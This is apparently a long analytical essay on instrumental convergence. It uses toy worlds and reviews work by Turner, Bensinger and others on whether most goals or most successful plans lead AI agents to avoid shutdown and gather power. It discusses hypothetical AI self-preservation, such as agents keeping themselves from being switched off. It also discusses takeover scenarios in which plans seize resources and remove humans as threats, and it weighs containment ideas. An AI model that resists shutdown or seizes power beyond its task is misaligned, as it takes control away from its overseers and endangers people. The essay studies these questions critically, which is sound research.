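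Measuring empowerment also involves arbitrary choices, such as the number of steps. Turner and colleagues describe a small world in which empowerment alternates between values depending on whether that number is odd or even. The choice of sensor matters more for questions about harm, because Klyubin and colleagues count only influence the agent can perceive. In their example, a neurosurgeon sees that you can make a certain neuron fire, but you would never know you had this ability if you never perceived the result. By the same reasoning, the ability to poison a river adds nothing to a factory robot's empowerment if the robot can't sense the river, even though people living downstream would call that ability power.

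In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) proved a link between empowerment and reward for worlds with finitely many states. Their agent has a set of ready-made skills and learns only afterwards which states carry rewards. If the rewards are independent random draws from the same bell curve, the agent's average reward from choosing the best skill is at least about half the information its skills convey, in suitable units. High empowerment therefore guarantees a certain level of average reward.

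The guarantee depends on treating all states alike. Ji and colleagues show that when rewards vary more in some respects than in others, a state can have enormous empowerment and still be almost useless to the agent, because the agent controls things that have little effect on its reward. Even with evenly spread rewards, more empowerment does not always mean better results. In one of their examples, one agent can reliably reach either of two destinations, while another has three destinations but sometimes lands in the wrong one. The first has more empowerment, but the second gets more reward on average. So one can measure empowerment without mentioning goals, but to claim that it helps an agent get what it wants, one still needs a distribution over goals.

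### Having power and going after it

Even a perfect measure of how much power an agent has would not show whether the agent sought it. Salge and colleagues stress that empowerment concerns what an agent *could* do, regardless of whether it ever does. A person who inherits a fortune gains power without seeking it, and many of the policies in the examples above similarly keep power without aiming to.

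One can test for this without asking about goals. Suppose a sign at the start of World B shows which of the four buttons will switch the agent off today. Because a policy covers every history, it includes a separate set of instructions for each sign. For any one sign, 0.3% of policies keep the agent on to the end. Only about one in ten billion (0.75^80) keeps it on whichever sign appears. A policy that passes this test changes which buttons it presses according to which one is dangerous, and that is much closer to what people mean by seeking power than a lucky run of colours is.

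The test works only where power is easy to lose. If the sign shows which button opens the workshop door, nearly 99% of policies end up inside no matter which sign appears, because they can get in by accident. To find out whether any of them seeks the workshop, we would have to make the door harder to open and see which policies still got in.

Measuring only how much power a policy holds at the end can mislead in the opposite direction. Ji and colleagues distinguish *being in control* from *actively exerting control*. In their example, a hiker on a mountain peak can take any trail down, but taking one means giving up the others. In one of their simulated worlds, an agent rewarded for empowerment itself picks up a key that opens extra rooms, goes to the most central spot it can reach and stays there. An agent whose goal was in one of those rooms would also pick up the key, but would then use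 it. Both agents seek power, but only the first still has all its options at the end.

Under a uniform count, policies that seek power in this sense are extremely rare in a world like B, but so are policies that do anything else well. Only about one policy in a trillion shows a particular sequence of 20 colours, which is a smaller share than passes the test with the signs. Power-seeking is rare under this count because a policy picked at random is unlikely to do anything reliably. Its share would be quite different if one counted only the policies that succeed at some task.

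## How does a count of goals become a count of policies?

Any way of counting goals also gives a way of counting policies. Suppose we draw a utility function at random, record the policy that is optimal for it, and repeat this many times. Some policies will come up often and others hardly ever. Each policy's share of the draws is its share of the *induced measure*. "Most goals favour staying on" means that policies that keep the agent on account for more than half of this measure.

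Two policies do equally well on every goal if they differ only after histories that neither ever reaches. In what follows, we split the draw equally among policies that tie for best.

To draw a goal at random, we give each outcome a random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely and each number independent of the others. Every outcome is then equally likely to get the highest number, and exact ties have probability zero. In a world without chance, an optimal agent brings about the outcome with the highest number. The share of goals for which the agent stays on therefore equals the share of outcomes in which it is on.

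### The two worlds again

In World A, the agent has one chance to switch itself off and then sets a light twice. Suppose first that goals concern action-observation histories, and that the agent still presses buttons after switching itself off, though they no longer do anything. The agent chooses between two buttons three times, which gives eight possible histories. It stays on in four of them, so half of all goals lead it to stay on.

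Observation histories record only the light, so they match World A's five complete runs. Four fifths of goals over these histories therefore keep the agent on. If goals concern only the final state, there are three outcomes (light at 0, light at 1, off), and two thirds of goals keep the agent on.

These shares determine the weight of each of the 128 policies in World A. Under action-observation goals, every policy gets 1/128, as in the uniform count. Under observation-history goals, each policy that stays on gets 1/80 and each one that switches off gets 1/320. Under final-state goals, each policy that stays on gets 1/96 and each one that switches off gets 1/192.

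World B has 20 steps, three colour buttons and an off button that works at any step. The same counting gives the right-hand column of this table.

| What goals can depend on | World A: share that stays on | World B: share that stays on |
|---|---|---|
| Actions and observations, with presses after shutdown included | 1/2 | 0.3% |
| Actions and observations, with the history ending at shutdown | 4/5 | about 2/3 |
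| Observations only | 4/5 | about 2/3 |
| Final state only | 2/3 | 3/4 |

The World B shares are the same as in the earlier counts of policies, complete runs (5.2 billion in all) and final states.

The first row matches the uniform policy count exactly, for every policy in both worlds. Each sequence of presses is equally likely to be the favourite, and each belongs to the same number of policies, so all policies get equal weight. But this holds only if an agent that is off still counts as choosing. If the history ends at shutdown, the share that stays on in World B rises from 0.3% to about two thirds.

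The uniform policy count implicitly lets an agent go on choosing after it has shut down. A policy that shuts the agent down at the first step still includes full instructions for all the histories that will never happen, and each version of those instructions counts as a separate policy. Making the same allowance explicitly may seem absurd, because a goal can depend on those later choices only if it assigns value to actions that no longer have any effect.

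The induced measure also differs from the uniform count in when agents switch off. A policy drawn from the uniform count presses "off" with probability one quarter at every step. Under observation-history goals, only one goal in 5.2 billion makes the agent press "off" at the first step, because only one run starts with that action. Among agents still on at the last step, one in four presses it. Eight ninths of these goals keep the agent on until the last step, and most of the switching off happens at that step.

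In World B, under observation-history goals, a single policy that stays on throughout gets about 275 billion times the weight of one that switches off immediately. Their runs are equally likely to be the favourite, but the short run's weight is split among a quarter of all policies, while the weight of any particular sequence of 20 colours is split among only about one policy in a trillion.

### A picture with ten thousand pixels

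Turner worked out the same contrast in a larger example. An agent watches a black-and-white picture of 100 by 100 pixels for 50 steps and chooses one pixel to flip at each step. If it flips the first pixel at the first step, it "dies", meaning nothing it does afterwards changes what it sees. If it flips the second pixel, it keeps full control for the remaining 49 steps.

Dying leaves one possible observation history, while flipping the second pixel leaves 10,000^49, or 10^196. If a utility function over observation histories makes dying the best choice, swapping the utility of the death history with that of any other history produces a new function that favours staying alive, and there are 10^196 such swaps. Turner concluded that, for every utility function, at least 10^196 out of every 10^196 + 1 rearrangements rate flipping the second pixel at least as highly as dying. The argument also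 covers a partial loss of control. An agent whose first action leaves it able to flip only two of the pixels still has 2^49 possible histories, but full control offers more than 10^181 times as many.

The effect vanishes when utility can also depend on actions. A dead agent can still "choose" a pixel at every step, so exactly as many action-observation histories follow the action that leads to death as the one that leads to survival. Swapping the utilities of these two sets of histories turns each goal that favours dying into one that favours living, and the reverse. Turner expected optimal behaviour for goals over action-observation histories to look like "random twitching".

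For state-based rewards, he used a two-by-two-pixel picture and an agent that cares about its long-run average reward, which depends only on the last picture. A living agent can see 16 possible pictures and a dead one has a single final state, so at least 16/17 of the rearrangements favour staying alive. Since every step flips exactly one pixel, only eight of the 16 pictures can occur at the last step, which lowers the share to 8/9 but doesn't change the comparison. With observation histories, the same example gives odds of about 3 × 10^29 to one.

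Turner therefore rated instrumental convergence as strong for observation histories, moderate for state-based goals and nonexistent for action-observation histories. He suggested that giving an ideal planner a random utility function over observation histories might be far more dangerous than giving an optimal reinforcement learner a random reward function.

World B reverses the top two places. Final-state goals keep the agent on in three quarters of cases, and observation-history goals in only two thirds. This is because the off button in World B is always available. The agent can switch off after any sequence of 1 to 19 colours, and each of these is a separate history that an observation-history goal could rank highest. Under final-state goals, all 1.7 billion are the same outcome. In Turner's example, the agent can die only at the start, so there is only one history in which it dies.

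His ranking returns in World B if we ask only what the agent does first and assume it collects a state's reward at every step it spends there. In one case in four, "off" has the highest reward and the agent presses the button immediately. Under observation-history goals, it does so in one case in 5.2 billion. The strength of convergence therefore depends both on what goals are about and on whether we ask about the next move or the whole run.

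The counting is more complicated when actions have random results. One of Turner's readers imagined that flipping the first pixel also turns on an orange or purple light at random, while flipping the second turns on a red, green or blue light at random. The first action then leads to a lottery with two possible results and the second to a lottery with three, and no swapping of outcomes can turn one lottery into the other. Turner agreed that when results are random, the theorem applies only if the two sets of options have a matching structure.

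Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, drew a random desire for each way the world might be and allowed for chance throughout. He found that, for any two options, the agent was equally likely to prefer either, but he also found biases towards leaving less to chance, preserving one's desires and having more choices later. Gallow later explained that the last bias arises because more contingency plans begin with a choice that leads to more choices. The greater uncertainty that comes with such a choice works against this bias, and he could not say in general which effect would be stronger.

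Strong convergence is compatible with even odds between two particular plans. In World B, each of the 5.2 billion runs is equally likely to be the favourite, but more of them involve staying on, so the favourite is more likely to be one of those.

### Does a logbook make an agent safe?

In an exchange with Turner, another commenter considered what happens when any environment gains a log that records every action the agent takes and affects nothing else. Because the state of the world now includes the log, no two sequences of actions ever lead to the same state, and the possible futures form a tree that branches equally at every point. POWER, averaged over independent random rewards for each state, is then the same everywhere, and most reward functions no longer favour one action over another. The commenter argued that it makes no sense for adding a log to stop instrumental convergence from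 applying.

The effect also occurs in World B. Without a log, 75% of final-state goals keep the agent on. If the final state includes a log that continues to record presses after shutdown, there are 4^20 final states and the share drops to 0.3%, even though the buttons and the light are unchanged.

Turner accepted that convergence disappears for goals drawn evenly over the enlarged set of states, but pointed out that the original goals still exist in the world with the log. A reward function that depends only on the light gives the same reward to every state with the same light, and avoiding shutdown is still the better choice under most such functions. An even draw now consists almost entirely of goals that depend on what the log contains.

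The commenter then asked what was special about a log. A security camera in the room would also record everything the agent did, and so would any world whose physics can run backwards, since its present state would reveal every past action (unless two actions have exactly the same effect). Turner answered that a camera would stop recording the agent's choices once someone had blown it up, whereas the log "supernaturally" continues. This changes the count, because if the log in World B closes at shutdown, the share that stays on is about two thirds instead of 0.3%. The commenter replied by imagining an agent shut in a small box, still able to move about but unable to affect anything outside. For most purposes this agent is as good as dead, but the state of the world still records every move it makes.

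A similar case is an agent that acts only by writing text. If its goals concern only the text so far, events in the world don't expand or limit what it can write next. Turner saw no particular reason for such an agent to write text that leads to humanity being disempowered. This reasoning doesn't apply to goals about the text's effects on the world.

Both sides of this dispute seem partly right, since the log does remove convergence from an even draw over states but would not make a real agent any safer. This suggests that an even draw over states was never a neutral description of what agents might want. It depended on someone sensibly leaving out of the state everything that people wouldn't expect an agent to care about. The commenter wanted to weight goals by how likely we are to meet a system that pursues them, which would give simple goals more weight. Turner agreed that the definition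 of POWER could include such weights, but didn't think their effect would be obvious.

### Any count of policies is also a count of goals

If someone rejects all these draws of goals and weights policies directly, some draw of goals will still produce whatever weights they choose. To construct it, we pick a policy at random according to those weights and use Shah's utility function for it, which gives a point for each action the policy would take. The chosen policy is optimal for that function. Policies that differ from it only in situations that never arise tie with it, but we can break the ties by requiring a policy to be the best one to follow after every history, including those it would never reach. Each policy is then the optimal one with probability equal to its original weight.

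So counting policies does not avoid the question of what goals are about. Giving every policy the same weight has the same result as drawing goals that assign an independent value to every press of every button, even presses that do nothing. People who count policies needn't believe that any agent has such goals, and they may have a good reason for their weights that has nothing to do with goals. But they can't object that counting goals requires assumptions while claiming that a uniform count of policies requires none.

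The equivalence doesn't hold in the other direction for every kind of goal. If goals can depend only on final states, some sets of weights over policies can't be produced.

### Policies that no final outcome explains

Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, considered a world without chance in which only the final state has value. A policy can depend on the time and the current state. They proved that some policies are optimal only in the trivial case where all final states have equal value.

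The theorem uses a stricter definition of an optimal policy than the one used for World B, because the policy has to make the best choice from every state, not just along the path from its starting point. Without this condition, the theorem would fail, because any policy that starts in one fixed place has to finish somewhere, and a goal that values only that final state would make the policy optimal.

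For example, the policy of always staying put was optimal in the two-room house only if both rooms were equally good. In a ten-room building where the agent can walk between any two rooms in one step, this condition applies to every pair of rooms, so all ten must be equally good.

The general proof works backwards from the end. Let V(S, t) be the highest final value that the agent can still reach from state S at time t. Then

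V(S, t) = the largest V(S′, t + 1) among the states S′ that the agent can reach next,

and a policy is optimal exactly when it always moves to a state where this number is largest. Suppose two states both allow a move to A or to B, and the policy goes to A from one of them and to B from the other. Then A and B must be equally good at that time. The final states that the policy would reach from A and from B must also have equal values. Such equalities can form chains, since if X equals Y and Y equals Z, then X equals Z. If the chains link every final state, only the trivial values fit the policy. Otherwise, the states fall into separate groups that one can rank by the policy's own choices, and that ranking supplies a goal for which the policy is optimal.

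In the ten-room building, the theorem excludes only about one policy in 2,756. The agent can reach any room in one step, so only its last move matters. The theorem excludes a policy only if its last moves from the ten rooms lead to ten different rooms. Every other policy leaves out at least one room. If no last move leads to the pantry, for example, the policy is optimal for the goal of ending up anywhere but the pantry.

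Being optimal for *some* goal about final states is therefore a weak condition, but the induced measure is much more selective. When each room has its own random value, one room is best, and an optimal policy must move the agent there on the last step from any room. Only one policy in a billion sends the agent to the same room from all ten, and the induced measure falls entirely on these policies.

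This is the sense in which state-based goals favour policies that steer. Wentworth and Lorell describe coherence as a condition on agents that optimise "at a distance", choosing now in order to influence something later. Their theorem depends on there being no reward along the way. If one may attach rewards to earlier steps, they can simply pay for whatever the policy does at each step, by enough to outweigh anything that comes later, and every policy is optimal again. For the same reason, they think Shah's observation misses what coherence arguments are about, which is whether one can model a system as maximising utility over some *specific* things, not over anything at all. (They add that Shah knew this and was using the observation to make another point.)

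The theorem extends to approximately optimal policies, because an inconsistent choice between A and B then means that their values are close instead of equal. But the proof does not cover an agent that is unsure which state it is in, which Wentworth and Lorell consider the more realistic case.

A commenter on the theorem asked why anyone should expect a superintelligence to have such goals. Shah had raised a similar question about earlier coherence arguments. The objection seems fair, since the theorem doesn't establish whether an agent will care about distant outcomes.

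### Rare among policies, common among optimal ones

A policy can steer towards one room without seeking power. Power-seeking can be rare among policies but common among optimal ones. For example, suppose an agent has one attempt at a six-digit lock. Behind the door are 99 different tools, and the agent can take one if it enters the right code. Otherwise, it gets nothing.

Only one policy in a million opens the door, but those few policies lead to 99 different results, one for each tool. All the other policies lead to the same result, going home empty-handed. If each of these 100 results has its own random value, then for 99% of goals the best result is getting one of the tools, which requires opening the door.

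The example depends on counting all the failures as one outcome and each tool as a separate outcome. If goals could also distinguish between wrong codes, there would be 999,999 failures and 99 tools, and only about one goal in 10,000 would favour opening the door. If the agent valued all 99 tools equally, the only outcomes would be "a tool" and "nothing", and the share of goals that favour opening the door would fall to half. The optimal policy must also include the correct code, which an agent that has never seen it is unlikely to guess.

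A commenter on Turner's work proposed a general version of this argument. Let f(π) be the features of the world that a policy π brings about, and let r be a function that values those features, so the policy's utility is r(f(π)). If the vast majority of policies lead to much the same features, while a small set of power-seeking policies can lead to a far wider range, then for most choices of r the best policy will come from the small set. The commenter imagined a neural network with two parts, one determining whether the system twitches or plans and the other specifying its aim. Changing the aim of a system that twitches alters little except the pattern of twitches, whereas a planning system with a new aim can produce quite different results.

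After thinking further, the commenter doubted that the argument worked as written. The lock example shows that the counting is sound when goals value each result independently. It doesn't show whether f behaves this way for the things an AI system might care about, and the logbook dispute shows that much depends on whether it does.

The same thing happens in the test with the signs in World B. A policy passes if it keeps the light on no matter which button is dangerous, and only about one policy in ten billion does. If every sign has some chance of appearing and goals depend only on the light's final state, which is either a colour or off, then three quarters of goals rank a colour highest. A policy that is optimal for any of these goals must avoid the dangerous button under all four signs, so 75% of goals lead to behaviour that almost no policy shows.

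If goals depend on the whole observation history instead, including the sign, the agent has a separate favourite run for each sign. The share of goals that keep the agent on under all four signs is two thirds to the fourth power, or about 20%. If goals also depend on every press before and after shutdown, the share is back to one in ten billion. The more details goals depend on, the less reason the agent has to behave consistently across situations.

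Thorstad raises a different worry about arguments that rearrange an agent's values. Suppose an agent values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less. If we swap the values of shutdown and a state in another room, the resulting agent would go to that room instead. But the original agent still has its original values, so it will shut itself down. Likewise, in World B, an agent whose favourite final state is "off" will press the button. Three quarters of random goals lead elsewhere, but that is evidence about this agent only if its goal came from something like a random draw.

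Programmers have tried such a draw in chess. A traditional chess program looks several moves ahead and scores the positions it finds, usually with a formula based on some knowledge of the game. In one experiment, programmers replaced the formula with random numbers, and versions that searched more deeply consistently beat those that searched less. This happened because a move that leaves a player with many legal moves later leads to more positions, and so to more chances of a very high random score. The deeper versions therefore tended to choose moves that gave their pieces more freedom, which is also an advantage in real chess. A program that looks only one move ahead gives each legal move one random number, so it has no such tendency.

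## What if only policies that succeed are counted?

Developers want a system that does something useful, and they discard candidates that can't. A count of every possible policy therefore gives nearly all its weight to behaviour that no one would use. An obvious fix is to set a task, exclude the policies that fail it and count how many of the rest seek power.

Two arguments count only the policies that succeed, but they reach opposite conclusions. In one, nearly every policy that passes a hard enough test is dangerous, while in the other, nearly every policy that passes will do only what the test required.

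### A random plan that works

Rob Bensinger made the alarming version of the argument in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with AI risk. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. Bensinger uses "plan" for a sequence of actions that pushes the world towards a hard-to-reach state, and he counts thoughts and written text as actions. His example of a hard feat is inventing fast whole-brain emulation, which means running a working copy of a human brain as software.

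Bensinger considers a plan drawn at random from all those that someone could write in a formal language, with weights that depend on length. All we know about the plan is that carrying it out would produce the emulation. Bensinger claims that carrying it out would also kill all humans, "with very high probability".

One reason he gives is that such a feat usually takes so much knowledge and technology that whoever achieves it could do many other dangerous things. Another is that a plan is more likely to succeed if it includes steps that gather resources and remove threats. People are both resources and threats, since our bodies, food, water and air are materials the plan could use for something else, and we might build a rival AI that carries out a different plan.

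Bensinger concludes that the danger is in the task itself, not in some murky feature of "agents". He thinks this seems odd because humans devised most of the impressive plans we know of, and humans have much the same values and ways of thinking. Ngo objected to this framing in a reply copied into the discussion of *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*. He was worried about agents that try to achieve goals, and said Bensinger was treating that worry as a misconception. Another participant defended Bensinger's emphasis, arguing that MIRI sees convergence as a property of problems.

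Bensinger points out in the comments on *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* that if the danger is in the sequence of actions, giving an AI no means of acting on the world doesn't help. An AI that only recommends a plan is then no safer than one that carries it out, as long as people follow the recommendation. People might hope to contain an AI this way if the danger came from the program itself.

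One commenter agreed that most short plans of this kind would be terrible, but for a different reason. Such a plan would probably amount to "run this program on your computers, then do what it tells you", and the program would be an extremely capable AI. The argument therefore looked circular to the commenter. Bensinger replied that it only had an extra step, since the plan would still kill us. But weighting by length does favor plans like the one the commenter described. A full design for a brain emulation would be very long, so a short plan has to get the design from somewhere else, and building something intelligent is one way to do that.

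Another commenter asked why lethal plans should dominate. If seizing control makes success nearly certain, a plan that does so will still work after many small changes, and those variants all add to the count. But a plan to take over the world may take longer to write down. In the usual weighting scheme, each extra binary digit halves a plan's weight, so 20 extra digits reduce it to about a millionth. The commenter also noted that an AI might take the first plan that seemed good enough, in which case the outcome would depend on how it searched.

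### How far a test can shift the odds

The claim that power makes success likelier can be put exactly. If we draw a plan and then learn that it succeeds,

odds that it is dangerous, after the test = odds before the test × (success rate of dangerous plans ÷ success rate of the others).

Suppose that one plan in 1,000 is dangerous because it seizes far more control than the task needs. If dangerous plans succeed 99% of the time and the others succeed half the time, about one in 500 successful plans is dangerous. Counting only successful plans has roughly doubled the dangerous share, which is still tiny. If the other plans succeed only once in a million attempts, 99.9% of successful plans are dangerous.

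So Bensinger's conclusion holds only if plans without power fail so much more often than dangerous plans that the difference outweighs how rare dangerous plans were to begin with. Showing that power is useful isn't enough. The condition could be true of some feats. Bensinger limits his claim to goals that are hard enough to reach, and he allows for exceptions even there, but he doesn't estimate how often plans succeed with or without power.

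### Programs that do the minimum

The 2018 post *Against Instrumental Convergence* applied a test to programs and reached the opposite conclusion. It claimed that most possible minds have no properties except those someone selected for. If we search for minds that can run a paperclip factory, we will find minds that run it just well enough to pass. One of them will go on to fill the universe with paperclips, but others will shut down once they have nothing to do, sit in an empty loop or write bad Harry Potter stories.

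A commenter asked what "random" meant here, arguing that a claim about random programs is largely meaningless without a stated distribution, because someone can always construct one that makes it true. The writer proposed starting with all programs (or perhaps all neural networks), weighted by length, discarding those that fail a fairly simple test, such as classifying a given set of cat pictures correctly, and drawing from the rest. The writer did not think the claim depended on the details, except under some convoluted distributions, and compared the procedure to picking a random point on a map and walking to the nearest place two kilometres above sea level, so that the altitude is chosen but everything else about the place is left to chance.

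This is close to Bensinger's procedure, since both weight by length and discard failures, but neither comes with a calculation. Quintin Pope raised the same objection to Bensinger's argument that the commenter had raised to the post. Any method of generating plans counts as random sampling under some distribution, he pointed out, so the conclusion needs stronger claims about which distribution is at work. Someone asked why it wasn't enough for the distribution to differ from the human one, since an arbitrary way of choosing plans is unlikely to produce the plans people would choose. Pope answered that people also learn in different ways from one another, yet they are not all hopelessly at odds.

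Another reply to the 2018 post concerned programs that reason backwards from a result to the steps that would produce it. Such a program may work out that gaining power would let it choose from many more futures. The commenter thought a random mind was more likely to reason this way than to have a neat utility function attached to a maximiser, because the ability is so useful for solving problems. If so, a hard enough test would favour such programs even though power isn't one of its criteria.

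The writer agreed that an intelligent machine should understand consequences, but denied that this implies anything about its behaviour. A machine that makes paperclips might understand that destroying the Earth would yield more of them, and care little for people, yet still not destroy it. The writer's other example was a chess program that starts from the goal of winning and searches for a way to reach it. If it searches only over chess moves, it will never find a plan to drug its opponent. A critic countered that the program would still show convergence *within* chess, by making moves that help in many different plans. It is harmless because it reasons about chess positions instead of the world around it.

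The critic seems to have the better explanation, but it doesn't refute the writer's main claim. A program can pass the cat-picture test without reasoning about the wider world, but it could hardly invent brain emulation without a good model of laboratories, supply chains and the people who run them. The writer granted that programs selected for doing some task are probably more dangerous than programs in general, but maintained that the dangerous fraction was still small. The writer added that acquiring a dangerous amount of power is hard and won't happen by accident.

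### A task in World B

Both conclusions can be right if they concern different tasks. We can calculate the difference in World B, the invented world with 20 steps, three colour buttons and an off button. Suppose a policy passes if the light is red at a particular step, and every passing policy has equal weight.

If the light must be red at step 20, every successful policy stays on to the end, because the light is never red when the agent is off. If it must be red at step 1, one press is enough to succeed. At each of the 19 remaining steps, one in four of the policies still on presses "off", so only 0.75^19 of the successful policies, or about 0.4%, stay on to the end. If the light must be red at step 10, the share is 0.75^10, or about 6%.

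The agent has to stay on until the step at which the light must be red, so every successful policy has the power the task *requires*. Under this count, passing the test is no evidence that the agent will keep any power *beyond* the task. Once the task is over, successful policies are no better at keeping the agent on than any others. After a red light at step 1, they last about three more steps on average, the same as an untested policy lasts from the start.

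Difficulty alone doesn't determine how much power a task requires. Suppose the agent must show red, green, blue, red and green in its first five steps. One policy in 1,024 does this, so the task is about as hard as showing a red light at step 20, which one policy in 946 does. But only 1.3% of the policies that show the five colours stay on to the end, whereas all the policies that show red at step 20 do. Guessing a password is hard in the same way as showing the five colours, and whoever guesses it needn't control anything for long. Bensinger's argument works only if a task is hard *because* it requires a great deal of control over the world.

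The middle column of figures below repeats these shares, and the last two show how they change under other ways of counting.

| Test | Policies that pass | Of those, share still on at the end | If policies respond only to the current light | If each complete run counts once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red at step 1 | 25% | 0.4% | 59% | 67% |
| Red at step 10 | 1.9% | 6% | 100% | 67% |
| Five set colours at the start | 0.1% | 1.3% | 100% | 67% |
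| Red at step 20 | 0.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Policies that respond only to the current light keep their power after the task ends. With three colours to show, such a policy soon repeats itself. If it is still on after ten steps, it is in a loop that doesn't include the off button, and it will stay there for as long as the world lasts. A policy that can respond differently to every history need not repeat itself, so we can't predict its next step from what it did during the test. Whether a test leads to lasting power therefore depends a great deal on how an agent's behaviour in the test extends to later steps.

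The last column is closer to Bensinger's count, because he samples plans and a plan is a single course of action. If each complete run counts once, two thirds of the runs that pass an early test stay on to the end. But he also weights plans by length. Suppose each press takes two binary digits to write down, enough to pick one of four buttons, and each digit halves the weight. Runs that end early then gain weight because they are shorter. The share that stays on after a red light at step 1 falls from 67% back to 0.4%, because the weights now match the uniform policy count exactly. The result would change again in a language with a "repeat" instruction, since "press red 20 times" is a short plan for staying on.

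So in World B, whether most successful plans keep power depends on the task, the weights and even the notation, unless the task itself lasts to the end.

Even then, the power a task requires need not be dangerous. A firm that builds a bridge has to control a construction site for a year or more, but that isn't a takeover. Bensinger's first reason, that success brings enough capability to do dangerous things, shows only that the successful plan could do harm. To show that it would, he relies on the further steps that gather resources and remove threats. Most of those steps gain more power than the task requires, unless no gentler plan could succeed.

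### Does every such count assume a psychology?

Turner (2026), in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, gives the name *success-conditioned convergence* to Bensinger's claim that most successful plans for a hard goal involve dangerous behaviour. Here "most" refers to plans for a fixed goal, whereas in instrumental convergence it refers to goals.

He argued against the idea that convergence is a fact about reality, or about the space of possible plans, and doesn't depend on the AI's psychology. He used "psychology" to mean anything that affects how the AI computes its next action, including its goals, rules of thumb and search methods.

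Turner grants that reality limits what a plan can achieve. In his example, he has a few minutes in a hallway with a one-way door at each end, one leading to bananas and the other to apples. No way of thinking will get him both fruits in time. But the layout doesn't determine which door he takes, or whether he leaves the hallway at all.

Turner argues that to predict an AI's behaviour, one has to assume a *plan-generating function*, a rule for picking a plan. One such rule picks the plan with the highest chance of success. Another discards every unsafe plan first and accepts a lower chance. Suppose the best plan overall would succeed nine times in ten and the best safe plan six times in ten. Turner calls this difference of 30 percentage points the *alignment tax*. Its size depends on the world, but the AI's psychology determines whether it accepts the lower chance of success. Drawing plans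 at random by length and discarding those that fail is another plan-generating function, so it is also an assumption about psychology.

A commenter pointed out that "psychology" is used very broadly here. If a perfect oracle stops an AI from ever taking an unsafe action, that AI has a different psychology from one without the oracle, because its unsafe policies get no weight. On this reading, psychology is just a set of weights over policies, and Turner's thesis comes close to the general point that "most" needs a measure.

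That point is correct, but it doesn't apply to every claim about successful plans. If the light must be red at step 20, all successful policies stay on under *any* weights that allow success, so we don't have to assume anything about how the agent chooses. Turner acknowledges this kind of case, which he calls the maximum alignment tax, where there is no safe way to succeed and the danger is in trying. He gives the example of torturing everyone forever, and adds that neither Bensinger nor Zack Davis, who had made a similar claim in a group discussion, thinks brain emulation is such a case.

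His argument does apply to power beyond the task. The 6% for a red light at step 10 comes from assuming that policies press "off" a quarter of the time. If they pressed it one time in a hundred, the figure would be 90%. The buttons and the task are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the weights.

Turner's argument shows that Bensinger needs an assumption about weights, but not that his assumption is bad. Another commenter compared the problem to two equal containers of gas joined by a sliding door. When someone closes the door, the particles will be split roughly evenly, and a good first explanation is that nearly all possible arrangements are roughly even. Even with only 100 particles, about one arrangement in 65 million billion has 90 or more on the left. In principle, a device could track every particle and open and shut the door so that particles pass in one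 direction only, but nobody takes this as a reason to doubt the prediction for an ordinary door.

The commenter claimed only that Turner had not shown AI to be unlike the gas, not that the two are alike. If most programs that lead to brain emulation also kill everyone, the commenter argued, that fact is interesting, and pointing out that some other distribution is possible in principle is a weak reply. Turner answered that it would still be wrong to blame the space of programs *instead of* the way we draw from it. The commenter thought blaming the space could be fair as a first explanation, as it is for the gas.

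Counting works for gas because almost any ordinary way of closing the door gives the same result, and long experience confirms this. We have no such experience with plans for brain emulation, and the figures for World B go from under 1% to 100% with changes that seem just as ordinary. Developers are also a little like the tracking device, because they try to rule out dangerous plans, though they may not be very good at it.

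Bensinger's position is closer to Turner's than the slogan about the task suggests. In a footnote to his MIRI post, Bensinger concedes that random plans are not a particularly good approximation of machine-learning systems. He argues that people trust plans because most are weak and because human brains produce them, and he expects neither to hold for advanced AI. He also thinks a solution would need machinery that draws from a much narrower range of plans that are safe but still powerful. How plans are drawn is therefore central to his view. Turner leaves open a weaker conjecture about training, that optimising hard for success will by default produce systems that choose dangerous plans, largely because unsafe plans are so numerous.

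### Vary the goal, then draw a plan

Turner also proved a result that combines the two kinds of "most". It concerns *satisficers*, agents that accept anything good enough. His satisficer chooses at random, with equal chances, among all outcomes whose expected utility reaches a threshold.

Turner found that, in the situations his theorems cover, satisficers tend to keep their options open under most rearrangements of any utility function, as optimal agents do. This result holds even though an AI that needs only 100 paperclips sounds safer than a maximiser and seems to have no reason to turn the planet into paperclips.

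In the reduced Pac-Man game, for example, the utilities 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to death, a cherry and an apple in six ways. A satisficer that accepts any outcome worth at least 5 is certain to choose a fruit in the two assignments where death is worth 0. In the other four, death and one fruit are both acceptable, and it picks each with probability one half. Death is therefore never the more likely choice. Averaged over all six assignments, the satisficer stays alive two thirds of the time, as often as an agent that always chooses the best outcome.

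Changing the threshold doesn't change this average, provided at least one outcome meets it. Across the six assignments, every outcome takes each utility equally often, so the satisficer picks every outcome equally often, and two of the three outcomes are fruits. Turner extended the result to any rule that depends only on expected utility, even one that seeks the lowest expected utility. The result doesn't cover a system that imitates people, because such a system doesn't choose by expected utility.

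The result is a mixed count. It first varies the goal, as the 2021 theorem does, and then draws at random from whatever passes, as Bensinger does. But this second draw is over outcomes, so each outcome that is good enough has the same chance of being drawn, no matter how few policies would bring it about.

In World B this matters a great deal. Suppose the four possible final states (red, green, blue and off) have random utilities, and the satisficer accepts a fixed number of the best ones. It can draw either from those states, as Turner's satisficer does, or from all the policies that lead to one of them.

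| Final states that are good enough | Stays on, drawing among states | Stays on, drawing among policies |
|---|---|---|
| The best one | 75% | 75% |
| The best two | 75% | 50% |
| The best three | 75% | 25% |
| All four | 75% | 0.3% |

When "off" is good enough, nearly every policy that reaches an acceptable state does so by switching off, because "off" is by far the easiest state to reach. A satisficer that picks at random among policies is therefore very likely to switch off unless its standards rule out "off", which happens less often the lower they are. If it picks at random among final states instead, it stays on three times in four, however low its standards.

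Turner makes the same distinction for the full game of Pac-Man. A player that moves at random dies early, but one that picks a possible ending at random and then steers towards it will probably have to survive the first level, because most endings come later. This second player must already know how to reach whichever ending it picks, though, and in World B almost no policy can reliably reach anything except "off".

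## Are capable agents simpler to describe by their behaviour or by their goals?

Giving every policy equal weight puts almost all the weight on policies that have no short description. A policy for World B makes about 367 billion choices among four buttons, so listing them takes about 733 billion binary digits, or 92 gigabytes. *Goals and short descriptions*, a post about what sets goal-directed policies apart, notes that most lookup tables are incompressible, meaning that they have no shorter description. Fewer than one World B policy in a million has a description even 30 digits shorter than its full table.

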